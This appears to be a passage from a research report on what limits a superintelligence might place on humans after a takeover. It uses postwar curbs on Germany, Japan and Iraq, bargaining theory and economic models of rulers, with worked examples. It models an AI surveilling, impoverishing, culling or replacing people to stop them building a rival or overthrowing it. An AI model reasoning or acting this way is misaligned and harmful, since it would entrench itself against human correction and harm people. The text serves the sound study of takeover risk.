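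**Medicine**, apart from brain research, contributes very little to building a rival AI. The draft agreement explicitly permits work on diagnosis and new drugs, and its technical body could allow medical training runs above the general limit. Some biological research could produce a deadly virus, but a virus would not harm an AI that no longer needed human workers. An AI that wanted people to survive might still restrict the most dangerous experiments, for much the same reasons governments do.

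The AI would gain almost nothing by banning **farming** technology. Crop varieties, irrigation and fertiliser don't help anyone build a superintelligence, and banning them would cause famine. Farmers would be affected only if the AI took away the computers in their machinery.

An AI could still have a reason to ban nearly everything, because general poverty makes every route to a rival harder. A poor society has fewer factories, less electricity and fewer people with time to study. Tegmark's Prometheus relies on this when it sends people back to medieval farming before destroying itself. Poverty would add little protection for an AI that stays and can watch people closely. Keeping people poor would make more sense for an AI that expected its surveillance to fail, and it would be one of the few protections left if people learned to build a superintelligence with very simple machines.

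### Limiting the population

A smaller human population could still build a rival AI, because a team that can build an advanced model is very small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and think the people critical to progress probably number in the hundreds. David Luan, who then ran an AI laboratory at Amazon, estimated in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a leading model.

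The proportion of people who become specialists depends on education and incentives. Five thousand specialists are about one in every 1.6 million people, and at that rate a world of 80 million would have only 50. But a city of a million people with good universities could train 150 if its people wanted to, and tens of millions of people may already have some basic technical knowledge of AI. To rule out a team of that size by limiting the population alone, the AI would have to reduce humanity to something like a few villages. Even that might not be enough if people had AI systems that could do the research for them.

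A smaller population would do more to prevent chip-making. The main chip and equipment companies employ about a million people, although there may be only a few thousand crucial experts. A country of two or three million could hardly run such an industry with present methods. But an AI that already controlled the supply of chips would not need this extra protection. Fewer people would probably also make discoveries more slowly, though by how much is uncertain.

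The remaining advantage of a smaller population is that fewer people would make fewer attempts to build a rival. Suppose each person has the same tiny chance, e, of building one in a given year without the AI noticing in time. With N people, the yearly risk is about N × e. The AI can reduce that risk tenfold by removing nine people out of ten, or by improving its surveillance enough to cut e tenfold. If Shulman is right about how few resources the guards would use, an AI that cares about each living person would sacrifice far less by improving surveillance. An AI that only wanted the species to continue could both remove people and improve surveillance without losing anything it valued.

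## Limits imposed on defeated states in Germany, Japan and Iraq

The victors of 1945 and 1991 had a security motive much like the one an AI would have after a takeover. They had beaten a dangerous enemy, left most of its people alive, and worried that it would recover. They restricted its factories, laboratories and imports, sometimes very broadly. Political scientists have a theory of why a stronger side imposes such limits instead of accepting a promise of good behaviour.

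### Why a rising power's promises fail

War destroys things that both sides want. Suppose two countries quarrel over land worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning a war, and each would lose 10 by fighting, whoever wins. Fighting is then worth 40 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each more than 40, such as an equal one.

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational leaders ever miss such deals, and found two convincing answers. One is that leaders know more about their own strength and resolve than the enemy does, and can gain by bluffing. The other is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it once power shifts.

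A longer example shows how a commitment problem leads to war. The land now yields 100 in each of two periods, and whoever wins a war takes everything from then on. In the first period, the stronger country would have a 90% chance of winning. But its rival is growing and would have a 70% chance of winning by the second period.

If the stronger country attacks at once, it can expect 0.9 × 200 − 10 = 170, and the rival can expect 0.1 × 200 − 10 = 10. If it waits, the rival can offer it at most the whole 100 in the first period. In the second period the stronger country could expect only 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20 from a war, so the rival will offer it 20 and keep 80. Waiting therefore gives the stronger country at most 120, so it attacks.

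Both countries would have preferred a deal that gave the stronger one 175 over the two periods and the rival 25. But the rival would then have to hand over at least 75 in the second period, when it could hand over only 20 if it broke the deal. Even if the rival's leaders promised the 75 sincerely, the other country would be foolish to believe them.

A cap on the rival's strength can make the attack unnecessary. If the rival's chance of winning in the second period were capped at 20%, a war then would be worth 70 to the stronger country. Adding the 100 from the first period gives 170, the same as it could expect from attacking at once. With a tighter cap, there is a peaceful division that both countries prefer to war. Fearon notes that a rising state can therefore gain by limiting its own strength. He suggests that this is why European powers that won territory sometimes let their neighbours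 take some too.

Baliga and Sjöström (2024), in *Causes of War*, call an attack of this kind a preventive war because it aims to stop a long-term shift in power. A preemptive war, by contrast, aims to forestall an attack that seems about to happen. Fearon stresses that the declining side in a preventive war need not expect an attack. It is trying to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival had grown. It also doesn't matter much whether the rival is aggressive by nature. In 1914, German leaders feared that a stronger Russia would push harder in the Balkans, and Russia could not have credibly promised to hold back. Fearon thinks this fear made Germany more willing to risk war but was probably not enough to cause the war by itself.

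In the models that Baliga and Sjöström survey, a state's strength depends on its wealth, so a concession makes the other side more dangerous. If strength rises smoothly with wealth, the two sides can often keep the peace through a long series of small, short-term deals. If strength jumps when wealth passes some threshold, there may be no deal that both sides will accept. Completing a rival AI would be such a jump. People who were 90% of the way to building one might be no more of a threat than people who had not started, but a year later they might have an ally as capable as the AI in power.

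### Humans as the rising power

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to AIs that are about as powerful as humanity and have conflicting goals. He treats the AIs as the rising side. More data and compute make them stronger, they may suddenly gain new abilities, and they may improve themselves, so humans cannot trust them to keep a bargain. To make war less likely, he proposes slowing the growth of AI capabilities and limiting the use of AI to improve AI. He also notes that some bargains would themselves shift power. Agreeing to an off-switch would immediately weaken the AIs, which makes compromise unusually difficult.

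After a takeover, the AI would be the established power, and humans would be the rising side if they could build a rival. An AI that capped human technology would be doing to people what Goldstein wants people to do to AIs, and for the same reason. People might honestly promise never to build another superintelligence, but they could not guarantee that their grandchildren, or a small group working in secret, would keep that promise.

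Goldstein warns that the model stops being useful when one side is vastly stronger. It doesn't explain how people treat ant-hills, for example, because people lose almost nothing by stepping on them. In the example above, if the stronger country is certain to win and loses nothing by fighting, an attack is worth the full 200, and no offer can beat that. The weaker side then survives only if the stronger side has some reason of its own to want it alive.

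This seriously limits the theory's use for a superintelligence, though it matters less for rival AIs. The ant-hill comparison describes humans as they are when the AI defeats them. A rival AI might be far closer to the first one in strength, and the model was built to analyse the prospect of such a shift. Fearon's reasoning therefore helps to explain why an AI would want a cap, but it gives little reason to expect humans could bargain over the terms.

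### German industry and research after 1945

The Allies had imposed narrower limits on Germany in 1919. The Treaty of Versailles restricted the German army to 100,000 men and banned tanks, submarines and military aircraft. Germany secretly trained pilots and tank crews in the Soviet Union. The Allied inspectors left in 1927, and when Hitler rearmed openly in 1935, France and Britain did not use force to stop him. Many Allied officials concluded that they should control the industry behind the weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

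In 1944 Henry Morgenthau, the US Treasury secretary, made the harshest proposal, which was to turn Germany into a mainly agricultural country. The Allies never fully adopted his plan, but in March 1946 they agreed on a milder version that would limit German industry to about half its 1938 level and living standards to the average of Germany's neighbours on the continent. It capped steel production at 5.8 million tonnes a year, about a quarter of 1938 output, and banned aircraft, ocean-going ships, some heavy machine tools and radio transmitters.

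Some of the restricted goods had civilian uses. Synthetic ammonia, for example, was needed to make both explosives and fertiliser. The plan marked ammonia production for eventual closure but let it continue until Germany could pay for imports, because people were already hungry.

A separate law in April 1946 banned applied research in nuclear physics, aerodynamics, rocket propulsion and several other fields, and required institutes to report regularly on all their other research. Meanwhile, the victors took much of the German expertise in these fields for themselves. The United States brought in more than 1,500 German scientists and engineers, and the Soviet Union took a comparable number.

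The limits on German industry soon became expensive for the United States and Britain, which helped enforce them. Germany had lost much of its farmland in the east and taken in millions of refugees, so it needed exports to buy food. In early 1946 the official ration in the British zone fell to about 1,000 calories a day. The United States and Britain were spending hundreds of millions of dollars a year to prevent famine in Germany.

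After visiting Germany in 1947, former US president Herbert Hoover reported that it could become a farming country only if 25 million people died or left. Severe limits on technology can therefore also limit population, even if the enforcer does not intend this.

The rest of western Europe was suffering too, since it had relied on German coal, steel and machinery. As relations with the Soviet Union broke down, the Western Allies also began to want a strong Germany on their side. They raised the steel limit in 1947 and again in 1949. West Germany exceeded the new limit in 1950, when the Korean War had made steel scarce, and the Allies did not force it to cut production.

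### Japan's cyclotrons and aircraft engineers

Japan's occupiers also began with broad restrictions. They banned atomic research, and in November 1945 American soldiers cut apart the country's five cyclotrons and dumped the pieces of several into the sea. Cyclotrons accelerate particles for experiments, and Japanese scientists had wanted to use theirs for biology and medicine. American physicists protested that cyclotrons were research instruments and not a practical way to make a bomb, and the US secretary of war admitted that the order to destroy them had been a mistake.

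The episode shows that an enforcer with complete physical control can still make mistakes. Officials in Washington knew that cyclotrons were related to atomic physics, but destroying them added almost no security. An AI would understand the science better, but there would be no group like the American physicists to embarrass it over its mistakes.

The occupiers of Japan banned all aviation, including teaching it, and many of the engineers moved to other fields. Former aircraft designers helped develop Japan's high-speed trains and its car industry, and another, Hideo Itokawa, launched the country's first experimental rockets in 1955. A ban on one technology can therefore speed up others, some just as useful to a military. An AI that closed one route to a rival might push talented people towards routes it had not considered.

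Japan's limits ended for much the same reasons as Germany's. The United States spent about $2 billion on aid to Japan, and from 1948 American officials wanted the country to support itself and serve as an ally in Asia. The peace treaty that took effect in 1952 removed the bans on atomic research and aviation.

| Limit | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| German steel production | 1946 | Raised in 1947 and 1949, gone by 1952 |
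| German research in nuclear physics, aerodynamics and rocketry | 1946 | 1955 in West Germany |
| Japanese atomic research | 1945 | 1952 |
| Japanese aircraft, including research and teaching | 1945 | 1952 |
| West German manufacture of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons | 1954 | Still in force for united Germany |

West Germany voluntarily accepted the limit in the last row as part of the agreement that restored its sovereignty and brought it into NATO, the Western military alliance. It covers only a few kinds of weapon, and West Germany became rich while obeying it. The limit has lasted more than seventy years, whereas the broader ones lasted less than a decade.

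Breadth may be only part of the explanation. American protection made such weapons less necessary for Germany, and most Germans came to oppose having them. The occupiers had worked to change public attitudes by removing Nazis from schools and newspapers and, in Japan, by drafting a constitution that renounced war. After that, much of the enforcement came from German and Japanese voters.

### Disarming Iraq

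In 1991 a coalition led by the United States drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left its ruler, Saddam Hussein, in power. The United Nations (UN) Security Council then ordered Iraq to give up its chemical and biological weapons, its nuclear programme, and all ballistic missiles with a range above 150 kilometres. UN inspectors went in to find and destroy them. MERIP's *Legalism and Realism in the Gulf* (1998) lists the other parts of the policy: embargoes on arms and civilian trade, zones where Iraqi aircraft could not fly, and occasional air strikes. It also reports that the inspectors destroyed more Iraqi weapons than the 1991 bombing had.

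Controlling imports proved harder than destroying missiles, because many goods have both civilian and military uses. Chlorine purifies drinking water but is also an ingredient in chemical weapons, and a tank that grows yeast can also grow anthrax. Iraqi officials said their plant at Al Hakam produced animal feed, but it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin, and the UN had it demolished in 1996.

From late 1996 Iraq could sell oil to buy food, medicine and other civilian supplies, but any member of the Security Council could hold up a contract. The United States did this far more often than any other member. By 2002 the contracts on hold were worth about $5 billion. That May the Council changed the rule so that Iraq could import anything not on a several-hundred-page list of suspicious goods. The UN had too few people in Iraq to check how each imported pump or tank was used, so officials had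 to judge contracts from the paperwork.

The embargo wrecked the Iraqi economy and impoverished ordinary people, while Saddam's government took a share of what remained. The most famous estimate of the harm, though, was wrong. It came from a survey that UNICEF carried out with the Iraqi government and published in 1999, which suggested that half a million more young children had died than earlier trends predicted. Surveys after 2003 found no such rise, and in 2017 the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded that the government had manipulated the figures. The suffering was still real enough to damage the policy. *The Gulf War's Afterlife* (2021) argues that the humanitarian problem badly harmed American foreign relations, and that Iraq and other states used it to undermine American leadership. Alterman writes in *Coercive Diplomacy against Iraq, 1990–98* that by the early 2000s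 the sanctions were visibly weakening as Iraqi officials became better at evading them.

Inspections could not remove doubts about whether Iraq still had banned weapons. In 1991 Iraq secretly destroyed many of its hidden weapons and did not keep full records, so inspectors could never match what it had bought and produced with what they could confirm was gone. In 1995 the head of the weapons programmes, a member of Saddam Hussein's family, fled the country, and inspectors learned of major activities they had missed. It was then reasonable to wonder what else they had missed, though little was left to find by that time.

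Iraq also had little incentive to be open. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, recounts that the first President Bush's administration said it would not lift sanctions until Saddam fell, although the UN resolution tied their removal to disarmament. *Sanctions with Inspectors* argues that this was the main obstacle to full transparency, because Iraqi leaders did not believe anything they did would end the sanctions. In Fearon's example only the rising side has trouble making a believable promise, but in Iraq the stronger side did too, and its threats lost some force because complying seemed to gain Iraq nothing.

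The inspectors left in 1998, just before American and British air strikes, and returned in November 2002. They found no stockpiles of banned weapons, but they did find missiles that had flown somewhat further than the permitted 150 kilometres, and Iraq began destroying them. The United States and its allies invaded anyway in March 2003. A team of more than a thousand people then searched the country for over a year. It found some old, decaying chemical shells but no stockpiles, and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

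### When watching costs more than war

*Economic Origins of War and Peace* (Coe, 2012) argues that containment had kept Iraq weak, but that the United States invaded in 2003 because its leaders thought containment had become more costly than war. The usual explanations are mistaken intelligence or fear of what Iraq might become.

In the earlier example, the two countries together lose 20 if they fight in the first period. Suppose the stronger country can hold its rival's chance of winning at 10%, but doing so uses up 12 of their combined wealth each period in patrols, inspections and lost trade, or 24 over two periods. Peace then leaves them 176 to divide, while together they can expect 180 from a war. No division of 176 can give both countries as much as they expect from fighting, so they fight even though the cap works.

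In Coe's account, containment was effective enough that American intelligence in 2002 still thought Iraq was five to seven years from a nuclear weapon. But the burden of the policy was growing. American firms lost business to competitors whose governments ignored the sanctions, troops in the region were exposed to terrorist attacks, and getting other countries to comply took more and more diplomatic effort. Meanwhile, the expected burden of a war was shrinking, because sanctions had weakened the Iraqi army and American forces had improved. American governments had also hoped that Iraqis would overthrow Saddam, but by 1999 that looked very unlikely.

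Prewar estimates do not settle whether war really looked cheaper than containment. One study that Coe cites put the cost of war at between $100 billion and $2 trillion. Another put war at $100–870 billion and containment at $300–700 billion, a range that falls entirely within its range for war. Neither study counted diplomatic or political damage. Coe thinks the estimates show how divided experts were, so the decision would have depended on what those in power believed. He also thinks the invasion could not have happened without the terrorist attacks of September 2001, which made the American public willing to accept it.

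Thies disagrees in *Why Containment Works*, arguing that containment was working well and that there was no reason to invade. Coe agrees that it was working, so their dispute is over whether containment was worth the burden of maintaining it. Coe's account explains better than most why the war came after a decade in which Iraq had grown weaker. It is less convincing as a full explanation, since the war would have been much harder to justify in public if people had been sure that Iraq had no weapons.

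Coe replies that Iraq could have removed the uncertainty at any time by letting inspectors look wherever they liked. But Coe underrates how hard it was to prove that no weapons remained, especially after Iraq had destroyed weapons without keeping proper records. Near-certainty came only when a large team could search Iraq under military occupation.

His most useful result for the question of AI is that the United States would have needed neither war nor containment if it had been able to watch Iraq perfectly, at no cost, and react instantly. Iraq would not have started a weapons programme, because it would have gained nothing by trying. The embargo on pumps and chlorine was largely a substitute for knowing how people used them.

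A superintelligence with the guards Carl Shulman describes would be close to this ideal case. If its monitoring took many resources or were unreliable, Coe's reasoning implies that it would tend first to impose broad caps and then to end the danger permanently. For the United States, ending the danger meant replacing a government. An AI could not install a friendly human government unless it could make people content with its rule, so it might otherwise have to destroy their technology or kill them.

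Patience can strengthen the case for permanently disarming an opponent. Baliga and Sjöström describe models in which two sides arm against each other every year. A war that permanently disarms the loser saves that later spending, so if both sides value the future enough, there may be no peaceful division that both prefer to war. An AI that planned for millions of years would value the future very highly, but if guarding humans used as few resources as Shulman thinks, ending the need for guards would save it almost nothing. Its patience would matter mainly because the risk of a rival accumulates over time.

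### What an AI would lack

The victors relaxed their limits on Germany and Japan because they wanted benefits such as exports, lower aid bills, and help against the Soviet Union. An AI that did all its own work would have no such reason unless it gained something from what humans produced. Rivalry between ruling AIs might change this. The United States and the Soviet Union each rebuilt their own part of Germany partly because they feared each other. An AI might similarly loosen the limits on its humans if they could help it against another AI, though ordinary human labour probably would not be enough.

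The victors also answered to voters, and the Americans needed other governments to help enforce the embargo on Iraq. Hunger in Germany and poverty in Iraq therefore had some influence on policy, even though Germans and Iraqis could not decide it. A lone AI would not need anyone's cooperation, so the decade or so that most of these limits lasted is a poor guide to how long an AI's would last. Nothing in the three cases suggests that restrictions end because the people under them dislike them.

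On the other hand, an AI would have less need for the broadest restrictions. The embargo on Iraq was meant to put pressure on Saddam Hussein as well as to keep weapons parts from him, and civilian poverty was part of that pressure. An AI that could enter any laboratory and stop the work would not need such pressure.

Humans would also struggle to prove that they had disarmed, perhaps more than Iraq did. Inspectors could not account for all of Iraq's missiles, and copies of an AI model are far easier to hide. People who had destroyed their copies would look the same as people who had not. Unless the AI controlled all the powerful hardware, it might keep searching for decades, as the inspectors in Iraq would have had to do.

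People would also have little reason to help with the search if they expected the limits to remain no matter what they did. The AI could offer to relax the limits as trust grew, but no court or ally could force it to do so. It would first have to build a record of keeping smaller promises, perhaps by returning confiscated computers on the dates it had announced.

The limits that lasted longest in Germany and Japan were those that most people there came to support. An AI could try to win similar support through schools and the media, with far more skill than the occupiers had. But its limits would be harder to justify, because the Germans and Japanese regained their independence within ten years, and an AI that meant to stay in power could not offer that.

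## Economic models of rulers who permit or block growth

The Allies let German and Japanese industry recover partly because they wanted what it produced. An AI that got some of its resources from human work might also want its subjects to prosper, which would conflict with the security motive. Economists have modelled both motives in human rulers, and one economist has recently applied part of this work to a superintelligence.

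### The settled ruler

In the 1920s, the warlords who controlled much of China taxed people heavily and kept much of the money. Yet most people under one of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, apparently preferred him to the roaming bandits he fought, although both only wanted to rob them. Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993) explains why.

In Olson's model, a roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next bandit. People who expect this produce very little. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can come back every year, so he collects more if he takes only a share and leaves people a reason to work. He also gains by preventing murder and paying for useful public works. If he takes a third of all income, he will keep spending on them until the last dollar raises the country's income by only three dollars, since one of the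 three comes back to him. Olson compares him to a rancher who waters and protects his cattle.

The comparison is only partly reassuring, because the settled ruler sets whatever tax brings in the most and spends the surplus on palaces and wars. He also restrains himself only if he expects to stay in power. A ruler who cares only about the coming year gains by seizing any farm or workshop worth more than a year's tax on it. Olson thinks this is why subjects could sincerely wish their king a long life.

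An AI would not grow old or worry about its heir, so it could have a much longer time horizon than any king. But its promises would be no easier to enforce than a king's, and Olson finds no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who respected their subjects' property.

### Thompson's superintelligence

Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, applies Olson's reasoning to a misaligned AI that gives human welfare no weight. The AI wants to make paperclips, which requires zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson starts with humans in a fairly strong position and then weakens it step by step.

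At first a human government can still punish the AI, for example by cutting its electricity or compute. Punishment hurts people too, so they will carry it out only if leaving the theft unpunished would hurt them more. In that case, the AI expects punishment and buys the zinc instead of stealing it.

Thompson then considers an AI that is too strong to punish but has equally strong neighbours. If it takes too much, people move some of their production into a neighbour's territory. A patient AI therefore takes a moderate amount every year and keeps its people, rather than taking one big haul followed by poor years.

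The case closest to a takeover has one AI and nowhere to flee. Humans have no moves left in this version, and the AI simply chooses between seizing everything and taxing. Let S be what it gets by seizing everything in the first year. Let s be the smaller amount it can seize in each later year, when people have little left and little reason to produce more. Let T be the yearly tax, and let δ be the value today of one unit received next year. Taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ), and seizing is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). The AI therefore taxes when

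δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is next year's loss of output, discounted, and the right side is the extra output the AI could take now. If S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the AI taxes as long as δ is at least 0.78. At a discount rate of 1% a year, δ is 0.99, so the AI would tax. Thompson expects an AI to be patient, because it can restore itself from backups and nearly all of its existence lies ahead. It might commit to a fixed tax schedule so that people would produce more. Thompson extends the argument to slavery, where a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education if they raised output.

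Finally, Thompson considers an AI with only one chance to take anything. People can respond by producing no more than they need to live on. The AI can't steal zinc that nobody has mined, so it may pay for the zinc in advance. If it isn't patient enough to do that, it leaves people alone at subsistence. The idea comes from the economist Peter Leeson's study of trade with bandits in precolonial Africa. This is the least convincing part of the argument because it assumes people can stop working, and slave-owners punished people who did.

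Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only when people can neither impose credible sanctions nor leave, and the AI is short-sighted.

In the model, human growth never endangers the AI. In the version with a single AI, the tax brings in the same amount every year and nothing people do affects the AI's hold on power, so they cannot build a rival however rich or skilled they become. Thompson writes that the AI may have an incentive to nurture humanity, but the equation compares only a high rate of taking with a lower one. A fixed number of miners using the same tools for a thousand years would satisfy it. The equation gives an AI a reason not to ruin people, which is weaker than a reason to let them invent things.

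Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), a post on an economics blog, raises an objection to Olson that bears on the same gap. It doubts that rulers such as Stalin and Mao were trying to maximise income, and suggests they may have wanted personal power. It adds that a settled ruler has more at stake than a roving one, and may resist reform harder for fear that a richer and freer society will overthrow him.

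### Growth that threatens the ruler

*Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models a ruler who taxes output and could adopt a better technology for free. The technology would raise his tax revenue and make him more popular, but it might also weaken his hold on power.

In these models, growth can threaten a ruler's power in several ways. New industries may enrich people who then compete for power. Industrialisation may also change which regions are restless, so a ruler who used to station his limited army in the known trouble spots has to spread it thinly over the whole country. An AI with several guards for every person would not have the second problem, because it would never need to guess where the trouble was.

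People who gain from growth might offer to compensate the ruler for losing power, but he could not make them pay once he had lost it (the commitment problem).

In the model, μ measures the ruler's advantage over challengers. If he permits a technology that multiplies output by α, his chance of staying in power is ½ + μ. If he blocks it, his advantage is γ times as large, but people blame him for the lost gain of α − 1, so his chance is ½ + γμ − (α − 1). Neither chance can go below 0 or above 1. He permits the technology when α times his chance of staying in power with it is at least as large as his chance without it. The table uses the illustrative values α = 1.2 and γ = 5.

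| Ruler's position | μ | Chance of staying if he permits | Chance of staying if he blocks | Relative worth of permitting and blocking | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong competition | 0 | 50% | 30% | 0.60 and 0.30 | Permit |
| In between | 0.2 | 70% | 100% | 0.84 and 1.00 | Block |
| Very secure | 0.5 | 100% | 100% | 1.20 and 1.00 | Permit |

A ruler who faces strong competition permits the technology because people would otherwise replace him with someone who would. A very secure ruler also permits it, because he will keep power either way and can collect the extra tax. A ruler between these extremes blocks it, because he is safe if nothing changes but vulnerable if something does.

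Acemoglu and Robinson use this model to interpret the spread of industry in the nineteenth century. In the United States, political elites were weak and competition for office was strong. British landowners were secure, partly because of the House of Lords, and could give up power slowly on terms they controlled. Both countries industrialised quickly. In Germany, the great landowners of the east at first opposed factories there because they feared socialism. After the 1850s they allied with industrialists to protect their position, and German industry grew rapidly.

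The rulers of Russia and Austria-Hungary are the examples of the in-between case. The Austrian emperor Francis I rejected a steam railway "lest revolution might come into the country". In Russia, officials under Nicholas I feared that factories would gather discontented workers in cities and that railways would let them travel. Austria changed course after the revolution of 1848, and Russia did so after losing the Crimean War in 1856. Russian manufacturing output per head rose by only a third between 1800 and 1860, then by a factor of two and a half by 1913. Russia also had a revolution in 1905, the kind of unrest the tsars had feared.

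Acemoglu and Robinson call these interpretations speculative, and some details are doubtful. They repeat a claim that Russia built only one railway line under Nicholas, but a short line out of St Petersburg opened in 1837 and a much longer one to Moscow in 1851. They also have no independent measure of how secure each ruler was, so it is easy to describe the rulers who allowed industry as secure after the fact. The quotations from the period are better evidence that some rulers opposed useful technology because they feared losing power.

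Outside threats can also make a ruler more permissive, because a backward country is easier to invade. Russia's defeat in the Crimean War and the arrival of American warships in Japan in 1853 both had this effect. An outside threat would probably not help people ruled by an AI, because the AI would respond by improving its own machines.

Acemoglu and Robinson's theory suggests that an AI would cap human growth most strictly when its control was solid but incomplete, as it would be soon after a takeover. If the AI later became completely secure, it would have less to fear from growth. Several AIs competing for human support might also permit growth, as long as that support was useful to them.

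The model has a second route out of stagnation, but it depends on replacing rulers, so it would be closed if nobody ever replaced the AI. In an extended version, the ruler also has income that does not depend on new technology, such as feudal dues. The more of this income he has, the more likely he is to block new technology. People occasionally replace a ruler anyway, and the new ruler always adopts the latest technology. After enough replacements, taxes on modern industry may exceed the old dues, and from then on no ruler wants to block new technology.

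### Patience can make a ruler stricter

Thompson's case for optimism about a lone AI depends on its patience. In *When is a State Predatory?* (2001), an earlier reply to Olson, Robinson finds that patience can have the opposite effect. In his model, a ruling group decides how much to spend on public works such as roads. Roads raise output but also make it easier for opponents to organise and take over.

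If power is not worth fighting over, Olson is right that a ruler with a larger share of national income invests more. Once power is valuable enough to attract challengers, a larger share also gives the ruler more to lose, so he may invest less. Income from natural resources makes his policy worse for the same reason. A patient ruler builds fewer roads because he puts more weight on the future income he would lose if overthrown.

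Robinson also sketches a version in which roads built this year bring benefits next year, so patience also gives a ruler a reason to build. He says only evidence can show which effect is stronger. For an AI, the answer would depend on the kind of growth. A patient ruler has good reason to improve the soil, which brings benefits for centuries and threatens nobody, but its patience is also a reason to block a chip factory it can't fully watch.

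### A worked example

This example is the report's own and uses invented numbers. Human output starts at 1 a year, and an AI takes 0.3 of it. The AI also earns w a year from its own mines and factories. It discounts the future at rate r, so a steady income of 1 a year is worth 1/r today. A new technology would double human output at once, but would add a chance q each year that people, or a rival AI they build, overthrow the AI and leave it with nothing.

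If the AI blocks the technology, its future income is worth (0.3 + w)/r. If it permits the technology, the tax doubles to 0.6 and the future is worth (0.6 + w)/(r + q), because a yearly chance of losing everything shrinks the value of later income just as impatience does. Permitting pays only if

q < 0.3r/(0.3 + w).

| Discount rate | Highest yearly risk accepted, w = 0 | Highest yearly risk accepted, w = 1,000 |
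|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 3 in a million |
| 0.01% | 1 in 10,000 | 3 in 100 million |
| 0.0001% | 1 in a million | 3 in 10 billion |

At a discount rate of 1%, an AI that lives entirely off human taxes would accept a 1% yearly risk of overthrow to double them. If it also had 1,000 units of its own income, it would accept a yearly risk of only about three in a million, because it would risk losing over three thousand times as much income for the same 0.3 units of extra tax. A more patient AI would accept even less risk. At a discount rate of 0.0001%, the richer AI would accept only about one in three billion per year, although under Thompson's model such an AI would be extremely unlikely to plunder anyone.

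A richer AI may also face less risk, since it can afford better guards and weapons. Once its income w is large, the risk of overthrow it will accept falls roughly in proportion, so ten times the income means accepting about a tenth of the risk. The AI therefore becomes more permissive as it gets richer if ten times the income makes an overthrow a hundred times less likely, but stricter if it makes an overthrow only five times less likely.

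Only income that a rival could seize should count toward w, because the AI would keep the rest whether or not it permitted the technology. An AI with industry around many stars might lose only its holdings near Earth in an uprising. If its only income near Earth were human taxes, it would again accept a risk of 1 in 100, however rich it was elsewhere. But it would have to be sure that a rival could not spread from Earth and attack its holdings elsewhere.

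The same formula can rank technologies. The AI would accept one that raises output by a fraction b if it added no more than 0.3br/(0.3 + w) to the yearly risk. With w = 1,000 and a discount rate of 1%, the limit for a variety of wheat that raises total output by 5% is about one in seven million a year. Better wheat adds practically no risk, so the AI would allow it. It would almost certainly block a new chip-making process that people ran themselves, even if the process raised output far more. An AI that taxed people would therefore have a reason to promote harmless progress and stop the dangerous kind, and the tax would give it no reason to want general stagnation.

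The example treats the gain as a single doubling. If a technology instead made output grow by half a percent a year forever, it would also double the present value of the tax at a 1% discount rate. The AI with w = 1,000 would still accept a risk of overthrow of about three in a million, but the AI with no other income would accept only 1 in 200, because more of the gain would come in later years, which an overthrow could take away. Growth close to 1% a year forever would be worth many times more, but humans confined to one planet could not sustain it, at least not in anything that takes land or energy.

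### Whether an AI would want what humans produce

All of this assumes that human output is worth something to the AI. Thompson defends the assumption with comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI can make either 1,000 kilograms of zinc or 1,000 machine designs, while a person can make either one kilogram of zinc or a hundredth of a design. Each kilogram the AI makes means one fewer design, so it gains by getting the kilogram from a person for anything less than a design. The person gains by accepting anything more than a hundredth of a design.

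The argument assumes that the people are there. They also need land, food and sunlight, which the AI could use for something else. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that a capable enough AI would stop trading with people once it could rearrange their atoms into "an even better trading partner". He adds in a footnote that it might prefer a drone it wouldn't have to pay. He thinks people keep cows partly because nobody can yet turn the same matter into something more useful, and that the number of cows may fall sharply once lab-grown meat is good enough.

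Yudkowsky similarly argues that comparative advantage does not imply that people can produce more with the sunlight falling on Earth than a superintelligence could. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* quotes his historical parallel, in which Europeans did not necessarily get richer by trading with Native Americans and leaving them their land, because the land could be worth more to the Europeans than the trade.

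A rough energy comparison supports Soares and Yudkowsky in the long run. Crops typically store around 1% of the sunlight that falls on a field, while ordinary solar panels turn over 20% of it into electricity, so machines could get at least twenty times as much energy from the same land. Human brains partly make up for this by running on about 20 watts, while a single H100 chip can draw 700. For some kinds of work, people might remain a better use of land than machines until the AI had much more efficient hardware, but it would be surprising if evolution had produced the most efficient worker that physics allows.

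*AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that machines are unlikely to displace people as they displaced horses, because people are far from perfect substitutes for AIs and can specialise in what they do relatively well. But it concedes that this is not a mathematical certainty, and its argument relies partly on humans owning the AIs and spending the profits on one another's services. A takeover would end that ownership. *On comparative advantage and AGI* notes that comparative advantage determines only who should do which job and doesn't guarantee that the pay will cover what a person needs.

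Thompson's model leaves out the option of replacing people. Suppose the AI collects 30 a year in tax, but could collect 40 a year from machines on the same land after spending 500 once to install them. At a discount rate of 5%, the extra 10 a year is worth 200, so the AI keeps taxing people. A more patient AI with a discount rate of 1% values the extra income at 1,000 and replaces them. Patience protects people from plunder in Thompson's model, but it makes replacement more attractive when the AI has that option.

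Two of Thompson's other safeguards fail for the same reason. People can't pressure an AI by moving to a neighbouring AI's territory or by refusing to mine zinc if neither AI wants the zinc. Thompson considers an AI that has no use for human goods and suggests that people could pay it to pollute less, but they would still need to have something it wanted.

### Trade with humans the AI has already spared

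The argument changes somewhat if the AI has already decided to keep people alive because it cares about them. It has then already committed to providing their habitat, so anything they make is an extra gain for it. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* reaches much the same conclusion, arguing that an AI will trade with people who already have some protection against seizure, but that the prospect of trade does not itself protect them.

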